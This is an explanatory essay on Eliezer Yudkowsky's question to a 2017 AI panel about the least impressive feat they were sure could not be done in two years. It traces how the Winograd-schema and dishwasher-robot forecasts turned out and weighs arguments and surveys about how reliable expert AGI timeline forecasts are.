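# Yudkowsky's "Least Impressive Accomplishment" Question to AI Experts

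## What Yudkowsky asked and what became of the two answers

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most likely in January 2017, for the "least impressive accomplishment that you are very confident cannot be done" within the next two years. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He told the story in an essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced as new. People who argue about how soon powerful AI will arrive often repeat the anecdote without the rest of the essay.

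Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. The two-year question called for a negative forecast, a claim that nobody will achieve a named feat by a given date, rather than a prediction of when AGI will come. Anyone can make a safe negative forecast by naming an enormous feat, but Yudkowsky asked for the "least impressive" one, so the panellists had to look for the easiest feat that they would still bet against. Whether one such forecast turns out right or wrong, it is little evidence of the forecaster's calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. About nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 90% confidence come true, and checking this takes many claims.

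### The panel

As Yudkowsky tells it, most of the panel agreed that AGI was very far off, while two equally famous members stayed quiet. In the question period, he remarked that the panel had just said progress would not be all that fast, and he asked his question to get something more concrete. After a silence, two panellists answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which the best recent score was somewhere in the fifties or sixties, and was quite confident that no technique would raise it to 80 or 90% in the next two years.

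So it is wrong to say that nobody answered. Yudkowsky did base his argument on the silence, which he took as a sign that the speakers' confidence that AGI was distant was not based on a model of progress. He also stresses that only two replies came, and that they were more tentative in tone than the speakers' pronouncements about AGI. That comparison implies that both replies came from people who had been calling AGI distant, not from the two who had stayed quiet. It is hard to judge how tentative the replies were. His wording of the Winograd answer is fairly firm, with a number, a deadline and an allowance for any method, and the account is one participant's recollection, published about nine months after the probable date.

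Yudkowsky names neither the conference nor the speakers. He mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was there, and jokes that if anyone named too easy a feat, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. He also gives two clues to when the conference took place. He cites a paper on Winograd schemas that could have been submitted at most 44 days after the conference, and in October 2017 he estimated that the Winograd forecast had a year left to run.

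All of this fits a meeting that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held at Asilomar in California. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists Yudkowsky among the participants and gives the programme. A session on the morning of 7 January covered whether, when and how human-level AI would happen. It closed with a panel of eight that included Hassabis, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute. The likely venue for the paper is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which extended its deadline that year by one day to 20 February, 44 days after 7 January.

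This is an inference, though a good one. Hassabis also sat on an afternoon panel that day about what would follow if somebody built AGI, but that panel fits the anecdote less well. The main conference opened on 6 January, which was also 44 days before IJCAI's original deadline, so we can identify the meeting from the dates more surely than the session. The institute lists a video of the morning panel, but until someone matches the recording to the story, nobody can fairly attribute either answer to a particular person. According to *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, an attendee's account on the blog Slate Star Codex, conference policy discouraged people from reporting who had said what, which may explain Yudkowsky's discretion.

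### The Winograd forecast

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In the best-known schema, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that relies on a rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" therefore gets one version right and the other wrong, and scores no better than the 50% expected from guessing. People usually score between 90 and 96%. Levesque and his collaborators also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words tend to occur together, because they wanted the test to require knowledge of how objects such as trophies and suitcases behave.

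In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz required a score of at least 90% for a prize. They expected a winning system to have enough common sense to be useful in planning, diagnosis and understanding stories. They planned two rounds because good schemas are slow to write (Davis wrote about three an hour). The first round used ordinary ambiguous pronouns, mostly from books and articles, and only systems that did well would advance to Winograd schemas.

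The contest was held once, in 2016. Six systems entered, the best got 58% of 60 pronoun problems right, and none came close to reaching the second round. This is probably the result in the fifties or sixties that the panellist had in mind. If so, the forecast started from a score on a related test. On the schemas themselves, machines then scored close to chance.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky thought the forecaster might be getting nervous. He recalled a big and unexpected breakthrough a few months after the panel. He cited a paper that reached 70% as an example of what could have appeared so soon, though it was not necessarily the one he remembered. Judging by the score and the deadline, the paper is almost certainly *Cause-Effect Knowledge Acquisition and Neural Association Model*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues. They searched news, Wikipedia and novels for pairs of events presented as cause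 and effect, collected about half a million, and trained a neural network to estimate how strongly any two events go together. Given a sentence about a man who couldn't lift his son because "he" was so heavy, the system compares how well "heavy" goes with "not lift" and with "not be lifted", and so picks the son.

The 70%, however, comes from 70 problems about cause and effect that Liu and colleagues picked by hand from the full test. They also marked the events that the network had to compare. Forty-nine right answers out of 70 is well above chance, but the sampling error alone is about eleven points either way, and versions of the same network with one layer more or fewer scored 64 and 66%. Hand-picked subsets had misled people before, when an earlier system with a reported 69% on its own selection of schemas fell to chance on a different selection. A related system from Liu's group got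 52.8% on the full set. Because Yudkowsky does not mention the selection, the forecast looked closer to failing than it was.

Most of the later scores come from Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), who surveyed a decade of attempts in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Several of them had helped to create or run the test. The standard collection has 273 sentences. The best score on it that they list from before January 2019 is from Trinh and Le's *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018). Trinh and Le substituted each candidate for the pronoun and used a language model, a program trained to predict text, to calculate which version was more probable.

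| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best of six contest entries | 60 pronoun problems, not schemas | 58% |
| February 2017 | Liu and colleagues | 70 hand-picked problems | 70% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le | All 273 sentences | 63.7% |
| 2018 | A rule-based system that searches for relevant knowledge | All 273 sentences | 57.1% |
| *January 2019* | *The two years end* | | |
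| February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI's language model | All 273 sentences | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | All 273 sentences | 72.5% |
| June or July 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook's successor to BERT | WNLI, a separate set built from unpublished schemas | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on some 40,000 similar sentences | All 273 sentences | 90.1% |

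The forecast held comfortably. A score of 63.7% means 174 correct sentences out of 273, and 80% would have required 219. About half a year later, in the summer of 2019, RoBERTa passed 80% on the separate set. By November a version of it had passed 90%, the higher of the panellist's two figures, on the standard collection. A three-year forecast would therefore have failed on any reading of "80, 90%".

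The scores at the deadline gave little sign of this. Machines had gained perhaps ten points on the full test in two years, then gained more than twenty-five in the next ten months. The later gain came from language models trained on enormous quantities of text and then tuned on pronoun problems. This approach hardly figured in the 2016 contest, where most entrants had hand-coded the knowledge that the published examples required. The panellist had ruled out success "regardless of the techniques people use", so a new technique like this could have proved the prediction wrong, but it came a few months too late.

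Passing the test turned out to mean much less than expected. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as its creators intended, but was not an adequate measure of common sense. Other researchers found that word association alone could settle 37 of the 273 sentences, despite the rule against it. For instance, people repair roofs but not fallen trees. Scores dropped considerably when another group tightened the scoring and corrected for clues in the data and for what the models had picked up in training. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice. The collection was also narrow, with only one schema that depends on what one person knows about another's beliefs.

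The designers' deeper mistake was to assume that a machine would have to resolve these pronouns as people appear to, by thinking about trophies and suitcases. Some colleagues had warned them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce ultra-clever brute-force techniques but no understanding, and Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, thought a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Kocijan and colleagues report that their own first author was that graduate student. Their low opinion of language models applies to the systems of 2022, which later ones have far surpassed. The objection to the test does not depend on that opinion, because a system could score highly with or without common sense. The panellist's forecast covered only the score.

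### The dishwasher forecast

Nobody kept a table of results for the other answer. It lacked resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. As Yudkowsky reports it, the answer was a single phrase about a robot not breaking dishes. It doesn't specify whose kitchen the robot would work in, how many dishes it would handle, whether it may practise on them beforehand, whether a person may help, or whether one success is enough.

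On the most lenient reading, the forecast was already false when it was made. *Robotic Grasping of Novel Objects using Vision*, a 2008 paper by Ashutosh Saxena, Justin Driemeyer and Andrew Ng of Stanford University, describes a robot arm that found places to grip objects it had never seen and used this skill to unload items from a dishwasher. But a person had first arranged the items neatly in the rack, and some of the robot's grasps failed. In June 2016, half a year before the panel, the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a film in which its four-legged SpotMini did the reverse task, putting a glass in a dishwasher. The company noted that the robot often relied on a person for high-level guidance. A panel of experts would have known of work like this, so whoever gave the answer surely meant something more demanding.

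They most likely meant a robot that does the chore as a household would want it done, and in January 2019 no company sold one. Some laboratory robot may have emptied a whole machine by then in a carefully staged demonstration, but on any ordinary understanding of the words, this forecast held too.

It has come under more pressure since, though it matters a great deal whether a person or software controls the robot. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried out NEO, a humanoid that the company 1X was offering for use in homes. It took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, with a 1X employee steering it through a virtual-reality headset. Such a demonstration shows that the hardware can hold a glass without crushing it, but not whether any software could direct the hardware. In January 2026 the Californian company Figure went further. Its humanoid unloaded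 and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in about four minutes and, by the company's account, without human intervention. If a single autonomous run is enough, the feat the panellist named was achievable about nine years after the question.

A household would want evidence from more runs than a four-minute film can show, even a genuine one. If a robot empties a dishwasher of twenty items every day and handles 99.9% of items safely, it will still break about seven a year. To show with 95% confidence that a robot is at least that careful, its maker would need about 3,000 items in a row without a breakage, or 150 full loads, preferably in kitchens new to the robot.

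## The case that long-range confidence had no model behind it

Both predictions held for the two years they covered, but Yudkowsky had written in 2017 that the experts' silence mattered more than their answers. He wanted to explain why people who could hardly say what would be impossible by 2019 had just sounded so sure about a much longer period.

The claim that AGI is at least ten years away is a very strong negative forecast, because it covers every technique that anyone may invent in that time. Someone entitled to that confidence must have some idea of how fast the field moves and how far it still has to go. That idea should also rule out some feats far short of AGI for the next two years, when researchers will make much less progress. Yudkowsky would accept a rough sense of which results would be shocking, but a person who had used even a rough model to reach the long-range conclusion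 should have had a few such feats ready to name. The panel did not, and he inferred that its confidence came from somewhere else. He calls the panel's pronouncements "socially desirable verbal behavior", meant to damp down hype about AGI and win some predictable applause.

Invented numbers can illustrate the step from ten years to two. Suppose progress towards AGI can be measured in units and runs at a constant but unknown rate. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance that the rate is above 3 units a year is 95% sure that the field will advance by no more than 6 units in two years and no more than 30 in ten. If she is also 95% sure that AGI won't arrive within ten years, she must place it beyond 30 units. She can then rule out any feat between 6 and 30 units for two years with at least 95% confidence, even though it falls short of AGI.

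The ideal answer to Yudkowsky's question lies just above 6 units, but her answer doesn't have to be close to that. If her beliefs about the rate follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a feat at 10 units has less than a 1% chance of arriving within two years. If she insisted on 99% confidence, the two-year line would move only to about 9.5 units. She does need to know roughly where particular feats lie on the scale, and critics of the inference doubt that anyone has to know this to think AGI is distant.

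Yudkowsky thinks the question made the panellists consult their expectations for the first time that session, and that they fell silent while they did so. He does not fault how they forecast once they began. He credits most of them with knowing their profession well enough to see that nobody can tell what researchers will publish next month, and that they had to leave generous room for two years of surprises. He can therefore praise their caution and still count it against what they had said earlier.

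He also accuses people who say that AGI is near of having no model. They should face the reverse of his question: what is the most impressive accomplishment that you are very confident somebody will achieve within two years?

### Why near and distant technologies feel alike

One panel's silence would be weak evidence for such a broad charge, but Yudkowsky first gives several reasons to expect that an expert's sense of how far off an advance is will poorly predict when it happens.

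Yudkowsky thinks that researchers who say AGI is fifty years away are often reporting that they don't see how to build it. They would feel much the same if it were two years away, because nobody can see the missing idea until someone has it. He does not claim that "fifty years" really means two. People also called powered flight decades away when it was decades away, and they were right. But if researchers feel the same as the date approaches, their forecasts give very little information about when AGI will arrive.

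Timing also depends on the best knowledge in the field, which most experts don't have. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. A physicist outside the project could still have thought a reactor was decades away while Fermi's was running. The comparison with AI is imperfect. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that the nuclear work was military and secret from early on, whereas AI laboratories published a great deal. A commenter answered that OpenAI had already begun to be less open, and that what counts is how open the field is shortly before AGI arrives.

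Heads of laboratories often stress how hard it is to get today's systems to do anything impressive. Yudkowsky replies that work at the frontier always feels like this, since nobody pays a top researcher to do what a student could do in a week. He asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole neural-network community can barely do to become something one graduate student can do in a week. The most common answer was five years. The poll was informal and he didn't know the respondents' credentials, but the answer matched his own impression. If it is roughly right, an estimate based on how hard the work is with this year's tools will be out of date long before the end of a fifty-year forecast.

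Yudkowsky compares AI researchers who call AGI decades away to Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford was careful to limit the remark to the methods and knowledge of the day, so he was describing the tools of 1933 rather than making a forecast. Yudkowsky thinks the AI researchers are also describing their tools, because they estimate how long AGI feels like it would take with what they have and know now, then present the result as a forecast.

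### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

Yudkowsky tells two stories to show how little warning even the inventors had. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he did it himself. Both stories have a basis in the sources, but Yudkowsky simplifies them.

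The fifty-year figure comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, when he was famous and joking at his own expense. In a passage quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web page about the 1901 glider, he instead recalled predicting that people would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the phrase as "Not within a thousand years". All three versions are recollections, and they agree that Wilbur was pessimistic but differ on how long he expected flight to take.

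He had reason to be gloomy, because the brothers' new glider, the largest anyone had flown, gave much less lift than they had calculated. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* reports that they built a wind tunnel that autumn and tested 38 model wings at 45 angles each. By mid-December they had found that a coefficient engineers had trusted for almost 150 years was wrong, and that a different curve would make a better wing. So within about four months of the low point, and still two years before they succeeded, they believed they knew how to proceed. The story supports Yudkowsky's claim that success can look remote when it is close, but it does not show that success looks remote until the very end, at least to the people doing the work.

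Fermi's figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, whose reminiscences appear in *The Intellectual Migration*. In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and someone might build a bomb. He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to urge Fermi to keep the matter secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the two went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that the splitting released neutrons and that a chain reaction would then work. When Rabi pressed him for a number, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

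Yudkowsky's 90% is 100% minus that ten per cent. But Fermi gave no date, and he had examined the idea. He had thought of it independently, discussed it at a private meeting in Washington, and set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them on 3 March, about a month after the conversation, and Fermi's experiment then showed them too. According to the introduction to a memoir by Anderson, who helped to build the pile, it first sustained a reaction on 2 December 1942, nearly four years after Fermi's "Nuts!".

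A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance is not proved wrong if it happens. *Failures in technology forecasting* makes this objection, and Yudkowsky had conceded something close to it four years before his essay. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), he wrote that Fermi's estimate "may have actually been justifiable". Every route to a nuclear weapon may have depended on the Earth having enough uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, so the weapons may have been barely possible. He still could not see why the figure should be 10% rather than 2% or 50%.

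The concession is gone from *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares ask what physical argument could have justified "Nuts!" and suggest that the idea may simply have felt crazy. Szilard records no argument, so they may be right about the first reaction. They also credit Fermi for changing his behaviour before the technology existed.

Even on the kinder reading, less than four years before Fermi built the first nuclear pile, he thought it would probably never work, because he lacked a measurement that nobody had yet made. Few people who heard him speak of a "remote possibility" would have guessed that he meant one in ten. A panel that describes probabilities in words instead of numbers can easily leave the same false impression.

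The stories don't show how often experts make such mistakes, because anyone who looks for famous failures will find a handful whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. They are a good reason not to treat an expert's "decades away" as settled, but they do little to show that experts' forecasts are generally worthless.

### One question in two wordings

Yudkowsky turned to a survey for evidence from more than a handful of people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. Most estimated when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a demanding version of AGI. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. A randomly chosen group instead estimated when all occupations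 would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The survey ran in 2016, and Yudkowsky, writing a year later, gives the figures as 44 and 121.

The two questions are nearly equivalent, since occupations consist of tasks. Yudkowsky attributed the 77-year gap to asking people for an estimate they cannot make when they have a sense of which answer is socially desirable. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

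A reader in the essay's comments offered a less damning explanation. The occupations group had first estimated when four jobs would be automated, then a job they expected to be among the last, and only then all jobs. Each answer pushes the next one later. Someone who has just said a hundred years for one job, for example, cannot consistently say 45 for all of them. The published medians fit this explanation well. Depending on where they had studied, respondents put the automation of truck drivers 10 to 13 years away, surgeons 31 to 46, and AI researchers 80 to 124.

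This probably explains much of the gap, but it does not make the numbers more trustworthy. The respondents knew AI research better than any other job, yet they expected machines to take it over decades later than their colleagues expected machines to do every task. The reader who proposed the explanation still thought the respondents had not spent five minutes considering the matter.

The gap persisted in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The forecasts were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Besides the influence of the preceding questions, they suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations", or may estimate when employers would adopt the machines rather than when someone could build them.

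The same survey contains a cleaner test that doesn't depend on any argument about tasks and occupations. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give the all-tasks milestone a 10, 50 and 90% chance. The other half gave its chance of happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups were asked about the same event with the same definition, but the forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second. A forecaster using a worked-out model of progress would give the same answer in either format.

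The surveys support Yudkowsky's view that experts' dates have little basis, but they lend less support to his account of the motive. The 2016 survey was confidential, so its respondents had no audience to applaud them. They also did not rule out AGI as firmly as the panel seems to have done. When the question was worded in terms of tasks, their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of success within nine years.

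### The argument in 2021

In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people can rarely predict with confidence when a new technology will arrive if it is more than a year or two away. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, he claims that people almost never get the timing right until the technology is two years away, "and often not even then". He thinks it is much easier to predict that AGI will arrive eventually. His examples are again flight and nuclear weapons, so the two-year figure is a rule of thumb based on the same few cases.

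The forecast Yudkowsky attacks in the dialogue was too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, and he did have a model. He used the retina to estimate the whole brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second, then extended the trend in computer speeds to find when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, almost exactly on time, but AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date also depends on how well researchers understand intelligence and on how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of understanding, neither of which Moravec could extrapolate. A forecaster can therefore have a model, get its measurable part right and still have no grounds for confidence about the date.

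Soares went further the same year, while explaining why he gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2070. Fifteen years earlier, he recalled, people had called AGI distant because machines could not recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, resolve Winograd schemas or help programmers. By 2021, he said, machines could do nearly all of these things, and the barriers people still named were vague. He could still suggest really good programming and theorem proving, but he thought a machine capable of those would be very close to AGI.

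This changes Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky held that a technology looks much the same from two years away as from fifty. Soares agrees about technologies that are close or fairly close, but thinks that very distant ones look different because experts can still point to specific technical hurdles. If he is right, a panel's struggle to name a feat it can safely call impossible is evidence about the state of AI as well as about the panel. Soares said that AGI might take another ten or twenty years, but that he would have no right to be surprised if it took two.

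Winograd schemas are a doubtful example on Soares's list, however, because machines learned to resolve them without acquiring the common sense they had seemed to require. Yudkowsky had likewise noticed that when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that narrow methods could play chess well, and only a little about progress towards AGI. Some of the barriers on Soares's list may have fallen because AI was getting closer to AGI, and others because experts had been wrong to think those barriers had anything to do with AGI.

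## The case that the silence shows little

The stories about flight and fission and the surveys of researchers give reasons to doubt experts' predictions of when things will happen, but they don't explain why this panel fell silent. If experts with a sound view of AI's progress would probably have fallen silent too, the silence is weak evidence that these experts lacked one.

### The town and the continent

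A traveller on foot can be sure that he won't reach another continent in two days, even if he doesn't know which town he will reach. Yudkowsky's question was like asking him to name the nearest town he was sure he wouldn't reach. That is hard to do with only a rough map, because the answer lies just beyond the furthest town he might reach. He could struggle to name it and still be right about places much further away.

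Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AGI is at 100 units of progress, and that a researcher believes the field advances by 1 to 8 units a year but has no idea where in that range the true rate lies. In two years the field will cover between 2 and 16 units, so she can't say whether anyone will achieve a feat at 5, 10 or 15. In ten years it will cover 80 at most. She would struggle to name the least impressive feat that is impossible within two years, but her beliefs would justify saying that AGI is more than a decade away.

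But she could have named something at 20. Getting there in two years would take 10 units a year, a rate that would also bring AGI in ten years. If progress is steady, then, she must be as sure that the feat won't happen in two years as she is that AGI won't arrive in ten. If progress speeds up, the prediction about the feat is the safer one. Only someone who expected the field to slow down could be sure about AGI and unsure about the feat, perhaps because she thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would soon run out of easy gains. A panellist with such a definite view of the course of progress could have said so.

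The words "least impressive" also make the question easy to get wrong. An expert who takes them literally looks for the easiest-seeming feat that she would still rule out. Some of her estimates of difficulty are wrong, and the feats whose difficulty she has overestimated are especially likely to be at that end of her list. She may be right about 95% of everything she rules out but much less reliable about the one item Yudkowsky wanted. He described the same danger in 2021, when he made his own predictions. Over two years, he said, he was up against many ideas he couldn't foresee and "a weird trick that worked better than I would've expected". A panellist with a decent model therefore had good reason to hesitate, though she could have allowed for this kind of error by naming something at 30 instead of 20.

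### Why a panel might keep quiet

Naming a specific feat is riskier for a panellist than saying "decades", because a laboratory might achieve the feat within a year, while the panellist may have retired before anyone can check the longer forecast. The panel also had no warning of the question, and a good answer takes time to find. Yudkowsky himself joked that Hassabis would set DeepMind to work on anything too easy, which is another reason not to answer.

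His essay even contains evidence that people often keep quiet about what they think when they are around others. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky uses the result to argue that people won't act on signs of approaching AGI until they can do so without looking foolish. The same result is a reason not to read much into a silence in front of an audience.

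Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, discusses the experiment in *Beyond Fire Alarms*. Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that people hide their fear when others are watching, but thinks this slows a group's response to danger rather than preventing it. She also thinks it makes public discussion of AI sound more relaxed than it should. If so, embarrassment could have made the panel's confident opening remarks less trustworthy, as Yudkowsky suspected, and the silence that followed less informative.

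Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows how little the silence should change someone's mind. Suppose a panel without a model of progress would fall silent with probability 0.9, and a panel with one would fall silent with probability 0.6, for the reasons above. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the panel had no model should then raise that to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. To raise it to 90%, the silence would have to be nine times as likely without a model as with one. If the first probability stayed at 0.9, experts with a model would have to answer promptly nine times in ten, in public and without preparation.

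If each silent panellist counts as a separate piece of evidence, the two who answered must count as well. Suppose that six panellists had called AGI distant and that the same numbers apply to each. An answer is then four times as likely from someone with a model (0.4 against 0.1), and four silences with two answers would lower the 50% to about 24%. This calculation is no more reliable than the first, because people on a panel influence one another, and once two had spoken the rest could feel excused from answering. But it shows that a different way of counting can easily reverse the conclusion.

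Yudkowsky's best reply is to point to the contrast in tone. The panellists spoke boldly to the same audience when they called AGI distant. If they were bold only about claims that nobody could check for decades, that is a reason to discount those claims. The joke about Hassabis also supports him, since an expert who is very confident that no technique will achieve a feat in two years has no reason to worry about DeepMind trying it. A private, written question with time to think would remove most of the social pressure. In the essay's comments, someone who helped to run surveys of AI researchers suggested asking them what they were confident would not happen within a given number of years.

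### Impressive to people, hard for machines

The example with units also assumes that feats that impress people more are harder for machines. AI researchers have known for decades that this is often false. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that "easy things are hard". Machines learned to play chess long before they could walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. This is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who also extrapolated computer speeds. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He thought this was because evolution had spent an enormously long time perfecting those skills. In a passage quoted in *On logic and generative AI* (2024),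 he called people "prodigious olympians" at them, so good that they make hard things look easy.

Recent systems are very different from those of 1988, but the mismatch remains. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models got 10.6%. Some of the gaps are outside perception. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes models that outperform experts at advanced tasks but make mistakes when adding two long numbers.

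*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared how difficult 100 puzzles of five kinds were for people and for three AI models. Its rough measures of difficulty were the time people took and the amount of reasoning the models wrote out. Among puzzles of the same kind, people and models largely agreed on which were harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. If this pattern holds for feats in general, an expert can use her own sense of difficulty to compare two feats of the same kind, but it may mislead her when she compares a robot's chore with a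 mathematical proof.

Even so, the paradox is a poor excuse for silence, because an expert who knows it can look for an answer among the things that children do without effort. Both panellists who answered chose something of this sort, and both forecasts held for the two years. Their choices suggest that they knew something about what is hard for machines, even if they had never used that knowledge to make a forecast before.

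A related argument is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's inference. AGI requires nearly every human ability, so it arrives only when machines acquire the last of them, and a forecaster can be sure that something will be missing without knowing what. Suppose that AGI needs 20 separate abilities, each with a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 arrive in that time is less than one in a thousand. If the yearly chance stays constant until an ability arrives, each ability has about a 21% chance of arriving within two years. The forecaster can then be almost certain that AGI is more than ten years away, but she can't be more than 79% confident that any particular ability is more than two years away.

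She could still have answered Yudkowsky by naming two of the abilities together, since the chance of getting both within two years is under 5%. Her near-certainty about AGI also depends on the abilities being independent. If one discovery would deliver all 20 at once, the chance of AGI within ten years is 70%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Training on huge amounts of text improved machines at many tasks at once, including Winograd schemas, but the resulting systems' abilities are very uneven. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) cites a model that completes half of tasks that would take a person 16 hours, yet says it is hard to predict what such models will fail at and why.

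### The record of early forecasts

Even without a model of progress, a panellist could also have been cautious because AI researchers had forecast human-level machines before and been wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this record for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, and found many of the original predictions and read them in context.

He found plenty of real over-optimism, mostly between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

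But Muehlhauser thinks that people often exaggerate the hype of those years. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as handling objects in rough surroundings and dealing with others face to face, so he may not have meant AGI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald", and it described a robot as nearly ready to explore the moon when the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

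Not everyone in the field shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in machines within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling them. A few prominent people were much too optimistic early on, but most of their successors learned to be careful, so experts had not been announcing AGI every few years since the 1950s.

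This history is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AGI is near, but it gives much less support to confident claims that AGI is far away. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has failed to happen, gives a crude measure of that support. If sixty years of research had passed without AGI by 2016, the rule gives a probability of 61/71, or 86%, that the next ten years would also pass without it. For the next fifty years, the probability is 55%. These figures may be too high, because the rule treats all years alike, and by 2016 the field had far more researchers and computing power than in its early decades.

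A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested another simple comparison. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Yudkowsky had complained that AGI seems equally far away until someone is about to build it, but a good forecast of a sudden event would follow the same pattern. At one roll a year, however, the chance of going ten years without a 1 is only 60%.

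In the essay's comments, Sarah Constantin, who thought AI was probably further off than Yudkowsky did, responded to his point that outsiders can't see what the leading project knows. She granted that a secret laboratory might already have strong AI, but thought that his point "doesn't seem probabilistic enough", because seeing no sign of such a project is at least weak evidence against it. A researcher who reasons in any of these ways may reasonably think that AGI is probably more than ten years away without having a list of impossible feats. None of these arguments would justify the certainty that Yudkowsky heard from the panel.

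### Yudkowsky's own near-term predictions

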